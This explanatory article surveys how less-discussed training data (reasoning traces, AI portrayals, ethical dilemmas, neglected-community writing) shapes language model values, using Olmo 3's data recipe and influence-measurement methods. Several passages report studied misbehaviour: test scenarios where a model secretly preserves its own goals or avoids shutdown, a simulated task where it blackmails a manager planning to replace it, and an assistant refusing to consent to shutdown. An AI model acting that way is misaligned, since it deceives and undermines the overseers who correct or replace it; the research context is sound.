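# Less-discussed kinds of training data and how they shape the values and behaviour of language models

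## What language models are trained on, and at which stages

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Developers make the model by adjusting its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until its predictions fit a very large body of example text. They do this in several stages, each using different examples.

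The examples a language model is trained on partly determine what it writes about right and wrong and how it handles tasks. Discussion of training data usually centres on text scraped from the web and ratings in which people pick the better of two answers. Less-discussed kinds include written-out reasoning, conversations about ethical dilemmas, documents that explain how a model should behave, portrayals of AI systems, professional material from fields such as medicine and law, and writing on morally neglected subjects such as the treatment of animals.

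Companies rarely publish their training data, so the clearest view comes from a model whose makers released all of theirs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model, built mainly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in versions of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 (2026) has since released Olmo Hybrid, which matches Olmo 3 on a common test of knowledge after training on 49 per cent fewer tokens. The proportions below are Ai2's choices, and a commercial laboratory may well make others.

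### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. Each training example is a stretch of plain text (up to 8,192 tokens for Olmo 3), such as a page about tomato blight or part of a court judgment. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this by minimising the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over all tokens xₜ. Nobody labels the text as true or kind. The model learns grammar and facts, and also the habits of many sorts of writer, such as how surgeons write notes, how people quarrel on forums and how novelists write robots' dialogue.

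Olmo 3's pretraining data, Dolma 3 Mix, has this composition:

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Scientific preprints | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
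| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supplies three quarters of the tokens. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion of its documents. Filtering out spam, adult sites, fragments and languages other than English left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A small classifier then scored each remaining page for quality. This score involves a judgement about content, because the classifier was trained on collections of explanatory answers and chatbot conversations as examples of quality, so a page presumably scores well when it resembles a helpful explanation. In one worked example, the bottom 40 per cent of pages are removed and the top 5 per cent appear seven times each.

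Repeating text in this way is called upsampling, and the table shows it for whole sources. Code appears at three times its available size and mathematical web pages at more than four times, while Wikipedia is cut by about a third. The Olmo team chose these proportions by training many tiny models on different mixes, scoring each model on tests of mathematics, code and question answering, and fitting a regression to predict which mix would score best. Choosing a mix by these scores also changes the share of every other subject, including moral ones, even though the procedure doesn't deliberately adjust them.

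Encyclopedias make up a much smaller share of training data than discussions of it suggest. Books and forums are harder to locate. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an earlier three-trillion-token corpus from the Olmo project, lists public-domain books and social media among the corpus's contents. The Olmo 3 table has no separate line for either, though the web crawl presumably still includes many forum threads.

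### Midtraining

*OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines midtraining as further training on a smaller, higher-quality data mixture, with a decaying learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), to improve targeted skills. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but many of the documents are now worked solutions, questions with answers, or conversations laid out as plain text.

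Olmo 3's midtraining mix holds 100 billion tokens, under 2 per cent of the pretraining total. Web pages and PDFs make up about 32 billion of them, code 20 billion, mathematics 19 billion, question-and-answer text 14 billion, reasoning traces 8.3 billion and instruction data 6 billion. A reasoning trace is a written record of the intermediate thinking that leads to an answer. Ettinger and colleagues label more than half of the mix synthetic, which mostly means that other language models wrote or rewrote it. Although the midtraining stage is small, it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8.

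A scarce kind of text can make up a larger share of the data in midtraining than in pretraining. A billion tokens would be less than 0.02 per cent of Olmo 3's pretraining data but 1 per cent of its midtraining data. The Olmo team held small, valuable sources back for midtraining because it thought they might make no difference earlier. But the number of midtraining tokens is fixed, so adding one kind of text displaces another. When the team tried a mix skewed towards mathematics, code and reasoning, the model averaged 60.8 on mathematics, compared with 57.3 for the final mix, but 69.6 on multiple-choice questions outside science, compared with 77.4.

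The model then trains on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on its size, to learn to handle long documents. Two thirds of that text comes from the midtraining mix.

### Post-training

At this point the model continues text but does not yet behave reliably as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning starts to change that. Each training example is now a conversation or task transcript, with a request and a response to imitate, and the model learns what sort of reply suits each sort of request.

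Olmo 3 Think is the variant that writes out its thinking before it answers, and the set for its smaller model has 2.27 million examples. Most of the prompts came from existing datasets, and other models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote the traces and answers. Mathematics and science account for 42 per cent of the examples and code for another 30. About 90,000 examples, or 4 per cent, are labelled "safety". Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used safety data from the same three sources in *Alignment Pretraining*. They observe that it focuses on misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, whereas they were concerned with deception and power-seeking by AI systems. One of the Olmo team's filters removed examples whose reasoning chains reflected Chinese political values, which suggests that a model trained on another model's reasoning can also pick up its values.

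Preference training uses a prompt with two responses, one marked as better, and raises the probability of that response relative to the other. In the familiar version, people mark the responses, and developers often train a second model to predict human ratings and use its predictions as a reward. Olmo 3 Think was instead trained on 200,000 pairs that no person marked. Each pair contains responses to the same prompt from a 32-billion-parameter model and a much weaker 0.6-billion-parameter model, and the stronger model's response counts as better. Ettinger and colleagues note that earlier work treated preference training mainly as a way to align models with human values, whereas they use it to improve reasoning.

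Reinforcement learning supplies no response to imitate at all. An example consists of a prompt and a means of scoring whatever the model writes. The model produces a group of attempts, and each attempt gets an advantage equal to its own reward minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = r(x, yᵢ) − mean(r(x, y₁), …, r(x, y_G))

If a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets three right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the average reward is 0.375. Training then makes the right attempts more probable with a weight of 0.625 and the wrong ones less probable with a weight of 0.375. Olmo 3 Think uses about 105,000 prompts for this kind of training. Programs check mathematics, code and instruction-following, while another language model scores general chat between 0 and 1. The chat score is the most likely place for opinions about good conduct to enter, because in open-ended chat the scoring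 model has no reference answer to compare with.

Training at this stage can also change behaviour that the data doesn't target. None of the four domains is safety, but the 32-billion-parameter model's score on the safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6 when the team ran reinforcement learning for roughly three times as many steps.

### Subject, format and stage

Here, a data category is a kind of training text identified by its subject and format. The training stage is not part of the definition, because developers can use the same category at several stages.

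The same dilemma can appear in training data as a textbook page, a chat or a reasoning trace, and the model can learn something different from each, even when the medical and ethical content is identical. For example, a competent adult might refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life. A textbook page on the case sets out the principle of consent and its exceptions for a general reader, which mainly gives the model knowledge. In a chat, a frightened junior doctor asks what to do that night, and the assistant has to decide how much to advise and when to send the doctor to a senior colleague. This gives the model an example of how an assistant deals with someone. A reasoning trace works through the case before reaching an answer, considering whether the patient understands the consequences, whether anyone is pressuring her, and what would change the conclusion. From this, the model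 can learn an order in which to weigh such questions.

The format of training data can change a model's test scores even when the words stay the same. The Olmo team tested midtraining on one set of conversations with and without the special markers that chat systems use to separate speakers. The score on a school mathematics test was 49.43 without the markers and 0 with them, because the model trained with them had begun to print them in its own output, which broke the script that read its answers. The zero was therefore not evidence that the model had forgotten its arithmetic or that the conversations were bad training data.

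The training method also matters. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned a model further on the better responses from their preference data, its average score dropped from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead trained it to prefer those same responses over the weak ones, the average rose to 72.9. So a finding that a category of data "helps" or "hurts" means little unless we know how and at what stage the model was trained on it.

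### Two senses of "underrepresented"

People who call a kind of text underrepresented may mean that it is rare in the corpus, or that it is rarely mentioned in public discussion of what shapes models. Wikipedia is a tiny share of the corpus but is often mentioned. Few accounts of model behaviour used to mention text about AI systems, yet a broad blocklist that Tice and colleagues built to catch such text flagged 9.3 per cent of their pretraining data.

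Reasoning traces are no longer rare in training corpora, at least in open recipes. They make up 8 per cent of Olmo 3's midtraining mix and supply the responses in the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 Think. Some developers introduce them earlier. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) devoted a fifth of a one-trillion-token pretraining run to reasoning-style data, drawn partly from a single dataset of 336 billion tokens. Traces on particular subjects may still be scarce, however. That dataset is 56 per cent mathematics and 17 per cent code, much like Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, and none of the sources in the Olmo lists appears from its name to be devoted to ethical deliberation.

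A source's share of the training data is also a poor guide to its influence. Wikipedia's 0.04 per cent is still 2.5 billion tokens, or perhaps 25,000 books' worth. Tice and colleagues shifted their models' choices with synthetic documents that made up only about 1 per cent of the training tokens.

### What "values" means in these experiments

In these experiments, "values" refers to regularities in a language model's output, whether or not the model has values in the way a person does. Researchers look for these regularities in three places.

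A model's stated views are the easiest evidence of its values to collect. A researcher asks the model, for example, whether it is ever right to lie to a patient, and records the answer. But a model trained on many codes of ethics can recite one whether or not it acts on it.

Some tests describe a situation to the model and ask it to choose from a fixed set of actions. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 such questions with the help of a language model. In one, the model must design its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly preserve the model's own goals. Each question has one aligned and one misaligned option, and the misaligned one always offers some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. Because small changes in wording and the order of the options can sway the result, the researchers averaged over eight versions of the prompt. They also mixed multiple-choice questions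 into midtraining so that the models would know the format. Models can take such a test before any post-training, which makes the test useful for studying early training data. However, it only measures which option a model selects when it is shown both.

A model's actions in simulated tasks come closest to the behaviour people worry about. The researcher gives the model tools and a job, such as managing a company's email, and lets it discover that it could blackmail a manager who plans to replace it. The researcher doesn't list blackmail as an option, and the model has to take several steps to carry it out. These tests cost more and require a model capable enough to do the job.

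The three results can differ. A model might condemn blackmail when asked, choose the honest one of two options, and still send a threatening email forty steps into a task in which nobody mentioned ethics. Training on statements about honesty could plausibly improve the first result without changing the last.

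## Arguments for adding kinds of text that are scarce

People argue for adding different kinds of scarce text to a model's training data because they see different gaps in it. For example, some think published work hides its reasoning and want reasoning traces, while others want writing from whole communities they think are missing from the web. Several of these people were thinking more about a model's abilities than its conduct, and an argument about ability does not by itself support a conclusion about values.

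### Published text leaves out the thinking behind it

A surgeon's case report describes the operation she chose and how the patient fared. It seldom mentions the plan she abandoned, or the scan that worried her for reasons she couldn't put into words. An argument for adding text can start from such omissions:

1. A language model learns to produce the kinds of text in its training data.
2. Published text mostly gives conclusions, without the thinking, failed attempts and practical skill that led to them.
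3. Good judgement depends on those missing parts.
4. Therefore, developers should add text that contains them.

There is good evidence for the second premise, at least in science. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) checked 23 machine-learning papers against 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing them, and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4 per cent. In battery research, according to *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), several groups may try and drop the same family of materials without publishing the failure. Training on more journal articles won't recover this knowledge, because no article contains it. Models also inherit the literature's bias towards positive results, according to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026). Accounts of success can mislead too. In a *Dwarkesh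 Patel Interview* from 2024, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen complained that papers replace the trial and error behind a discovery with a nice-sounding story.

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat web text as the compressed result of a longer process of thought. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, they tested whether supplying the missing thought helps a language model. They cut mathematical web pages into chunks and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write the background knowledge and reasoning that could have led to each chunk. An ordinary model learns p(X), the probability of the text. Theirs learned p(Z, X) = p(Z) p(X | Z), where Z is the thought behind the text. After further pretraining on this data, a model with 1.1 billion parameters scored 25.4 per cent on MATH, a test of competition problems, compared with 5.7 per cent after training on the raw pages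 and 19.4 per cent after training on paraphrases in a step-by-step style.

This supports the argument as it applies to mathematics, but the added thoughts were clean explanations, such as why one centres data before analysing its variance. They contained no hesitation or dead ends, and GPT-4o-mini had no access to what the original author was thinking. A valid mathematical explanation is useful whoever writes it, but a model trained on tidy justifications of moral decisions might only get better at justifying whatever verdict it has reached. So the third premise still needs evidence that written-out thinking improves conduct. MIRI (2021), an AI safety institute, proposed its Visible Thoughts Project for a different reason, to make models easier to understand.

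Records of failure can also have a drawback. When Liu and colleagues gave AI agents the failed attempts from earlier research, the agents worked faster on open-ended tasks, but the records could also keep a capable agent from trying anything new. The agents read these records while working rather than training on them, so training may not have the same effects.

### Several values fit the same examples

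Suppose a fine-tuning set contains a thousand conversations in which an assistant refuses to give a caller someone else's account details. A model that cares about privacy would behave this way, but so would one that follows company policy or one that avoids anything it might get blamed for. These models would behave differently from one another if company policy required a breach of privacy.

1. Demonstrations show what to do and often leave open why.
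2. Several sets of values can therefore produce the same behaviour on every training example.
3. Those values lead to different behaviour in new situations.
4. Text that explains the reasons makes the intended values more likely than the others.
5. Therefore, developers should add such text.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) defends a general version of the first three premises. Two neural networks can do equally well on their training data while computing their answers in different ways, and then generalise differently. This is called underspecification. It also means that we can't infer from a good score on a safety test which values produced it, unless the test includes situations where the possible values would lead to different behaviour.

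Their second claim is more worrying. Even if the data fully specified the right behaviour, training might settle on a simpler behaviour that fits slightly less well. They derive this from the mathematics of Bayesian inference, in which a learner weighs every possible solution by how well it fits the data. Given n examples, the log-odds of a simple solution over a complex one are approximately

Δℓ · n + Δλ · log n

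Δℓ is the complex solution's average error minus the simple one's, which is negative because the complex solution fits better. Δλ is the same difference in complexity, which is positive. The simple solution remains favoured as long as n / log n is less than Δλ / (−Δℓ). For example, if the complex solution's error were 0.01 lower and its complexity 10 higher, the simple one would remain favoured until about 9,100 examples.

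Real training may resemble Bayesian inference, but it isn't the same. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025) in which small models approached a simple solution before moving to a complex one. But in that experiment the simple solution generalised, while the complex one had memorised its examples. A preference for simplicity could therefore help alignment if the intended value is simpler than the alternatives. For example, "don't deceive people" may well be simpler than "don't deceive people who could find out".

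*You Are What You Eat* does not defend the fourth premise. It calls for research into how data shapes a model's internal structure, and rejects the view that trial and error will be enough. It compares AI to steam engines, which engineers improved by tinkering until higher pressures led to fatal accidents. Researchers have since used preferences about cheese to test a separate question, whether explanations change what a model learns from examples. A model could learn an explanation as a fact about its developers and still act on a shortcut.

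### Early data fills the gaps in later training

If post-training leaves several possibilities open, something else has to settle which one the model adopts. Bayes' rule gives a simple picture. Let A be a candid AI assistant, B a self-protective one, and D the post-training examples:

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = P(A) / P(B) × P(D | A) / P(D | B)

If both assistants would have behaved identically in the examples, the last ratio is 1 and the examples don't change the odds. A model that assigned a candid assistant three times the probability of a self-protective one before the examples would still do so afterwards.

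Tice and colleagues make this argument in *Alignment Pretraining*. They use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of good and bad behaviour that a model predicts from an AI assistant before any post-training.

1. Pretraining text gives a model expectations about how AI systems behave.
2. Post-training covers only some of the situations the model will meet.
3. In the remaining situations, the model acts on its earlier expectations.
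4. Therefore, developers should add early text in which AI systems behave well.

Their experiment with synthetic documents gives the first premise some support, and open safety data's narrow focus on misuse supports the second. The third is harder to establish, because post-training on honesty about computer code might also make a model honest about its own mistakes, or about plans to replace it, without examples of either. Early data would then have a much smaller gap to fill.

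Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite research in which a little further fine-tuning undid a model's safety training. This suggests that post-training can leave older tendencies in place. It doesn't show that the model reverts to behaviour it learned from pretraining text about AI systems, since the new fine-tuning data could also have taught it the bad behaviour.

### What nobody writes down

Some values may be missing from a model because few people who hold them write online.

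1. Models learn about people's values mainly from text.
2. Many people and subjects hardly appear in the text that developers collect.
3. A model won't take account of values that are missing from its training data.
4. Therefore, people should publish more about them, and developers should include what they write.

Campaigns that ask people to write about animals rely on this argument, but its best-known advocate is Branwen, who usually writes as Gwern. In *You Should Write More Online*, he argues that people who stop writing erase their preferences and goals from future models. He thinks writing now matters especially because later models will train on text that earlier models produce, so even a small influence could carry forward. In the *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, he compares writing to voting with tokens and says that almost nobody outside the leading laboratories has any other influence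 on models.

His evidence is mostly about well-known individuals. He reports that some models slip into a mentor character called "Gwern". He also says models treat the journalist Kevin Roose badly because they have learned about his published conversation with Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot. Much has been written by and about both men. An ordinary blogger might have no detectable effect, and neither case shows a writer's moral views changing how models treat anyone else.

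Other writers have narrower aims. Dan Kagan-Kans's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* (The American Scholar, 2025) describes how the economist Tyler Cowen began to write partly for AI systems in order to influence the people who ask chatbots questions. Cowen leaves out introductory background because a model already has it.

In *Writing for LLMs So They Listen*, which he labels as speculation, Gwern advises writers to put their text on pages that crawlers can reach without a login. He recommends writing about odd incidents, unusual preferences, practical knowledge that "everyone knows", and life in cultures with little writing, rather than news, politics and facts that are easy to look up. He suggests that writers explaining how to solve a problem give the general approach, the dead ends and the plausible wrong answers, and spend less time on each calculation. He also advises putting a warning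 that a quotation is wrong before the quotation, because a model predicts words in order and would otherwise learn the error first.

He prefers nonfiction to fiction because models learn that a novel's facts hold only inside the novel. Chatbots don't recommend Harry Potter's Floo Network as a real way to travel, for example. He also advises against writing stories that pose as real accounts of AI behaviour, because he expects capable models to recognise that they are invented. His ideal text is a farmer's account of building a fence, written in an African language with very little text online. It would cover the materials the farmer rejected, what broke, and how the neighbours eventually agreed to help.

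Data pipelines can filter out such text. Olmo 3's English-only filter would have removed the farmer's account, and its quality classifier might have marked down a rambling memoir. Gwern supports his preference for nonfiction by saying that developers commonly give extra weight to sources such as Wikipedia, but the Olmo team gave Wikipedia less weight. Gwern's warning about contrived texts can't apply to every model, because the synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues used did have an effect.

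The third premise also treats knowing about a value and acting on it as the same thing. A model that has never encountered a community's burial customs can respect them only by luck. But web text contains both defences and condemnations of cruelty, and a model that has read both still has to behave in one way or the other. Adding the farmer's account would probably help a model answer questions about his village, but it is much less certain that it would make the model weigh his interests when nobody mentions him.

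### Values come from taking part in social life

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose changing the whole pretraining corpus because they consider post-training too superficial to give a model stable values. They compare their approach to raising a child.

1. People acquire values such as trust and empathy by taking part in relationships, more than by watching them.
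2. Pretraining presents a model with other people's exchanges, in which it has no part.
3. Values that a model learns early, together with its knowledge and skills, are harder to remove.
4. Therefore, developers should rewrite pretraining text as the experience of a single "I" who takes part in social life.

In the simplest version, *Moby Dick* would begin with an added sentence in which the narrator says he is reading the book today. In a more elaborate one, a kind grandfather would teach the narrator about forestry and talk about looking after the land. The material would start with simple definitions of honesty, then move to historical cases of corruption, and then to dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. Aydin and colleagues hope that passing all the model's knowledge through one character will make it hard to use that knowledge against the character's values.

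They ran no experiment, and the proposal doesn't fit its own first premise well. The model would learn from a scripted conversation as it learns from any other text, by predicting the next token, in the grandfather's lines as well as the narrator's. Nobody would respond to anything it did. When a child lies to her grandfather, she sees his disappointment, but the model would only read about it. Reinforcement learning is closer to taking part, although a numerical score is a poor substitute for a relationship.

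First-person text might still work for another reason. A consistent, decent narrator could give the model a strong expectation about how to behave. This is the argument about early data applied to one format. If that is why it works, the childhood analogy adds little, and third-person stories about a decent AI system might work just as well.

Aydin and colleagues suggest that existing models rewrite the corpus, which would be expensive because it could run to petabytes. The new model would then get its values from models whose own values they consider superficial. They answer that the existing models behave well when nobody is trying to manipulate them. That deals with deliberate attacks, but a mild, constant bias in an existing model would still enter every document it rewrote. They also accept that some companies would prefer a base model without fixed values, and that early alignment may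 be only one layer of protection among several.

### Objections

Scott Alexander doubts that writers can have much influence on a model's beliefs. In *Writing For The AIs* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), he says he thinks a good essay for atheism wouldn't make future models more atheist, because companies will train their models to be neutral about religion. Even if they didn't, he expects their other training to change the models' religious opinions as a side effect, much as training for helpfulness seems to push models towards Buddhism.

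That last point is a serious challenge to the argument about early data. Where post-training contains no examples, the model might extend what it learned in post-training and make no use of its earlier expectations. Unlike the argument about early data, Alexander's account predicts that models with different pretraining data should converge after the same post-training, even on subjects that the post-training didn't cover.

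Alexander then supposes that alignment training somehow played no part. If a model averages all the opinions in its corpus, one essay will have almost no effect next to thousands of years of religious writing. If it thinks the question through for itself, a superintelligent model will go far beyond the essay's reasoning. Writing would matter only if models fell somewhere between these cases, and he sees no theory of AI motivation under which they would.

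Today's models arguably fall in between. They predict text from its context and don't average over everything they have read. When few pages cover a subject, one more could noticeably change what a model writes about it. This helps the farmer more than the atheist, since a great deal has already been written about the largest moral questions.

Some alignment researchers make a more general version of this objection. They argue that the choice of training texts has very little effect, because small amounts of text won't change a system that already has strong motives of its own. The objection is strong for individual writers but much weaker for laboratories. An essay of 6,000 tokens would be about a billionth of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Alexander mentions a strategy of publishing 5,000 related novels, which at 100,000 tokens each would still make up less than 0.01 per cent of the mix. But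 a developer could put them all in the midtraining data, where they would make up 0.5 per cent, and could also repeat them or commission more.

Capable models may also be able to infer what their training data leaves out. The experiment by Ruan and colleagues provides some evidence for this. GPT-4o-mini filled in missing reasoning well enough to teach another model, and in a further test the 1.1-billion-parameter model improved over three rounds of training on its own written thoughts. Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher interviewed by The American Scholar, found the influence that human writing might have on much smarter systems "rather uninspiring".

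Models can best infer missing information when it follows from what they already have, as the steps of a proof often do. However intelligent a model is, it can't work out which batch of an unpublished material cracked in a laboratory unless it can repeat the experiment. Gwern similarly expects AI systems to take over most of what he writes, so he tries to record his preferences, because an AI cannot decide for you which ice cream you like. A model can also infer a value without adopting it. A very capable model might understand that its developers wanted it to protect privacy and still have learned only to avoid blame.

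Alexander also has a moral objection. Some values, such as freedom and fairness, let people with different ideals live together, and he suspects that an AI willing to consult human opinion would already need to have these. Other values are particular to a person or a culture, and he doesn't think a writer should impose them on future generations. This objection matters more for developers than for essayists, because developers have more influence over models. It also complicates the case for adding writing from missing communities, since helping a model understand a community is easier to defend than making the model share that community's views.

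### Evidence for and against each argument

Each argument predicts a difference between models that are alike except for part of their training data.

| Argument | Would support it | Would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Published text leaves out thinking | Models trained on moral decisions with the thinking behind them act better in new cases than models trained on the decisions alone | The added thinking improves explanations but not actions |
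| Several values fit the same examples | Models trained on identical demonstrations but different explanations act differently in new situations, each in line with its explanation | The models give different reasons but act alike |
| Early data fills gaps | Changing only the early text changes conduct after identical post-training, especially in situations the post-training left out | The difference disappears after post-training, even in those situations |
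| Missing people and subjects | Adding their writing leads a model to consider their interests unprompted | The model describes them more accurately when asked but acts as before |
| Values come from taking part | First-person text produces values that are harder to remove than third-person text with the same content does | Both formats work equally well |

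## How the influence of a kind of data is measured

The most direct way to find out how a kind of text affects a language model is by intervention, which means training one model with the text and an otherwise identical model without it, then comparing their behaviour. Training data attribution instead starts from something a finished model wrote, such as a plea not to be shut down, and estimates which training texts contributed to it. Intervention gives better evidence about cause, but researchers have to think of the category first and pay for the training. Attribution can find texts that nobody suspected, although its estimates still need to be checked by intervention.

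### Training with and without a category

Tice and colleagues built a set of models that differ only in their data about AI alignment, so if the models behave differently, that data is the likely cause. Keeping everything else the same is hard, though, because adding a billion tokens of discussion about hospital ethics, for example, either displaces other text or makes training longer.

The experimenter must also decide which change to study. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) separates three changes that are easy to confuse. Let f be a score for behaviour, such as the share of honest answers, and θ the parameters that training produces.

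- Removing a document z changes the score by f(θ₋z) − f(θ).
- Giving z slightly more weight changes the score at the rate ∂f(θ_ε)/∂ε at ε = 0, where 1 + ε is the document's weight.
- Replacing the data mix w with another mix w′ changes the score by f(θ_w′) − f(θ_w).

A model trained on no text about medical consent might give terrible advice on the subject, while a model trained on twice the usual amount might do no better than one trained on the usual amount. An experimenter who only removed the text could wrongly conclude that adding more would help.

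Chance is a further difficulty. Two models can train on the same data and still differ, because they started from different random parameters or saw the documents in a different order. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected error of any prediction f̂ about a newly trained model into two terms:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

E stands for the average over repeated training runs. A better prediction method can shrink the first term. The second is the variation between runs, which knowing more about the data won't reduce. If two runs on the same data typically differ by three points on an honesty test, a three-point gap between a model trained with the ethics discussions and one trained without them is weak evidence that the discussions had an effect. Repeating each run several times would help, but pretraining a large model even once is expensive, as Chang,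 Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*.

Researchers can reduce the compute an intervention needs by using small models or by adding the text in midtraining or fine-tuning, but the result may not hold for larger models or at other stages of training. Even a well-controlled intervention on a whole category of data does not show which documents in it mattered. Matlin and colleagues add that a change to the data can work without confirming the reason for trying it.

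### Influence functions

Influence functions come from statistics and are decades older than language models. They estimate what a document does to a model without training the model again. The idea is that training has settled on parameters where the total loss is at a minimum. (Loss is the error that training reduces, and it is high when the model gives the actual text a low probability.) A little extra weight on document z would shift that minimum slightly, which would slightly change the loss on q, the output under study. Per unit of extra weight, the loss on q changes by approximately

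−∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- L(q) is the loss on the query q, usually a prompt together with the answer we want to explain, and L(z) is the loss on the training document z.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient of that loss: a list with one number per parameter, giving how fast the loss on z rises as the parameter increases. ∇L(q) is the same list for the query.
- H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives of the total training loss. It records how sharply the loss curves as the parameters move away from the minimum. Where the curve is sharp, the training data hold the parameters firmly in place.
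- H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. It converts a pull on the parameters into the distance they move.
- The ᵀ lays the query's gradient out as a row, so that the multiplication gives a single number.

The formula follows from the fact that the total gradient is zero at the minimum of the training loss. Extra weight ε on document z adds a gradient of ε∇L(z), and moving the parameters by δ adds about Hδ. These two changes must cancel at the new minimum, so δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z). The loss on q changes by about ∇L(q)ᵀδ, and dividing by ε gives the formula. A negative score means that more weight on z would make the answer in q more likely.

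For example, a model with two parameters could have H = diag(4, 1) and ∇L(q) = (2, 1). Its loss would curve four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second.

| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ∇L(z) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Plain dot product with ∇L(q) | 4 | 2 |
| H⁻¹∇L(z) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Influence score | −1 | −2 |

The plain dot product ranks A above B, because the query is twice as sensitive to the first parameter as to the second. But the rest of the data constrain the second parameter only weakly, so a pull of the same strength moves it four times as far as the first. B therefore has twice the influence of A.

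This is one reason to think a scarce text could matter more than its share of the corpus suggests. One document can move the model a long way in a direction that few others constrain, but this effect weakens as the corpus gains similar documents. If a developer added enough text like B to raise the curvature along the second parameter from 1 to 4, B's score would shrink to −0.5, half the size of A's.

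A rare subject also needn't correspond to a weakly constrained direction. A page about one village's burial customs shares its grammar, vocabulary and much of its moral language with millions of other pages, so it may mostly affect parameters that those pages already constrain. Weak constraint also gives harmful text more influence. If B's gradient were (0, −2), for example, its score would be +2 and it would make the answer less likely.

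### From the formula to working tools

H has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 64 billion billion entries, so practical methods have to approximate H or do without it.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere used an approximation of H to measure influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model previously studied with influence functions had 300 million. In one test, they looked for the training passages that most influenced an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages only shared words with the refusal, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer called Hal seems lonely and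 wants the crew to stay, and the second was about a man close to death in a desert.

The Hal passage fits the idea that fiction about AI shapes how assistants behave, but the evidence is weak. The refusal came from a fine-tuned assistant, while the calculation used a pretrained model and only a fraction of its corpus. The desert story also suggests that the wish to survive may have mattered more than the presence of an AI. Grosse and colleagues warned that influence scores in neural networks are a poor match for the effect of retraining. A year later, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found poor results in most of the settings they tried. One explanation they offer is that a model's parameters can change without its behaviour changing.

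Later methods are more accurate or cover more data. TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, can search an entire pretraining corpus of 365 million passages, or 160 billion tokens, for a model with 8 billion parameters. It computes a gradient for each passage, scales down the entries for parameters whose gradients are usually large, and compresses the result to 65,536 numbers. It then applies an approximate Hessian correction and sets the length of every gradient to 1, so that long passages don't score higher just for their length. A passage's score is the dot product of its processed gradient and the query's gradient, processed the same way. The compressed gradients take up 87 terabytes, but researchers can reuse them for every query.

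Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on simple facts, such as which country a college is in. A keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact, with at least one in its top ten results for 84.5 per cent of queries, compared with 51.5 per cent for TrackStar. But training the model for one more step on a passage retrieved by TrackStar raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for a passage from the keyword search.

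One query asked where Alemayehu Shumye died. The model correctly answered Addis Ababa, and the most influential passage was about a professor in California with the same first name. The model may have inferred a nationality from the name. Values could work similarly, and the texts that make a model candid might not be about candour. Some results are just noise, though. For a query about the city where Cadillac was founded, the most influential passage was an announcement for a comics podcast.

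MAGIC, a method by Ilyas and Engstrom, avoids approximating H by working backwards through a training run one step at a time. It computes exactly how a tiny change in each example's weight would have altered the final model. To test it, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small Google model, many times, leaving out a different random 1 per cent of the examples each time. MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while older methods did no better than guessing. The predictions apply to one particular run with its random choices fixed, so variation between runs doesn't affect them.

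Each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and the predictions get worse when a fifth of the data is missing. Both limits matter for studying a category, which may be a large block of similar texts. If a researcher wants to know how a chosen category affects a hundred test scenarios, retraining once without that category takes less compute than querying each scenario, unless the average effect is enough and can be estimated with a single query.

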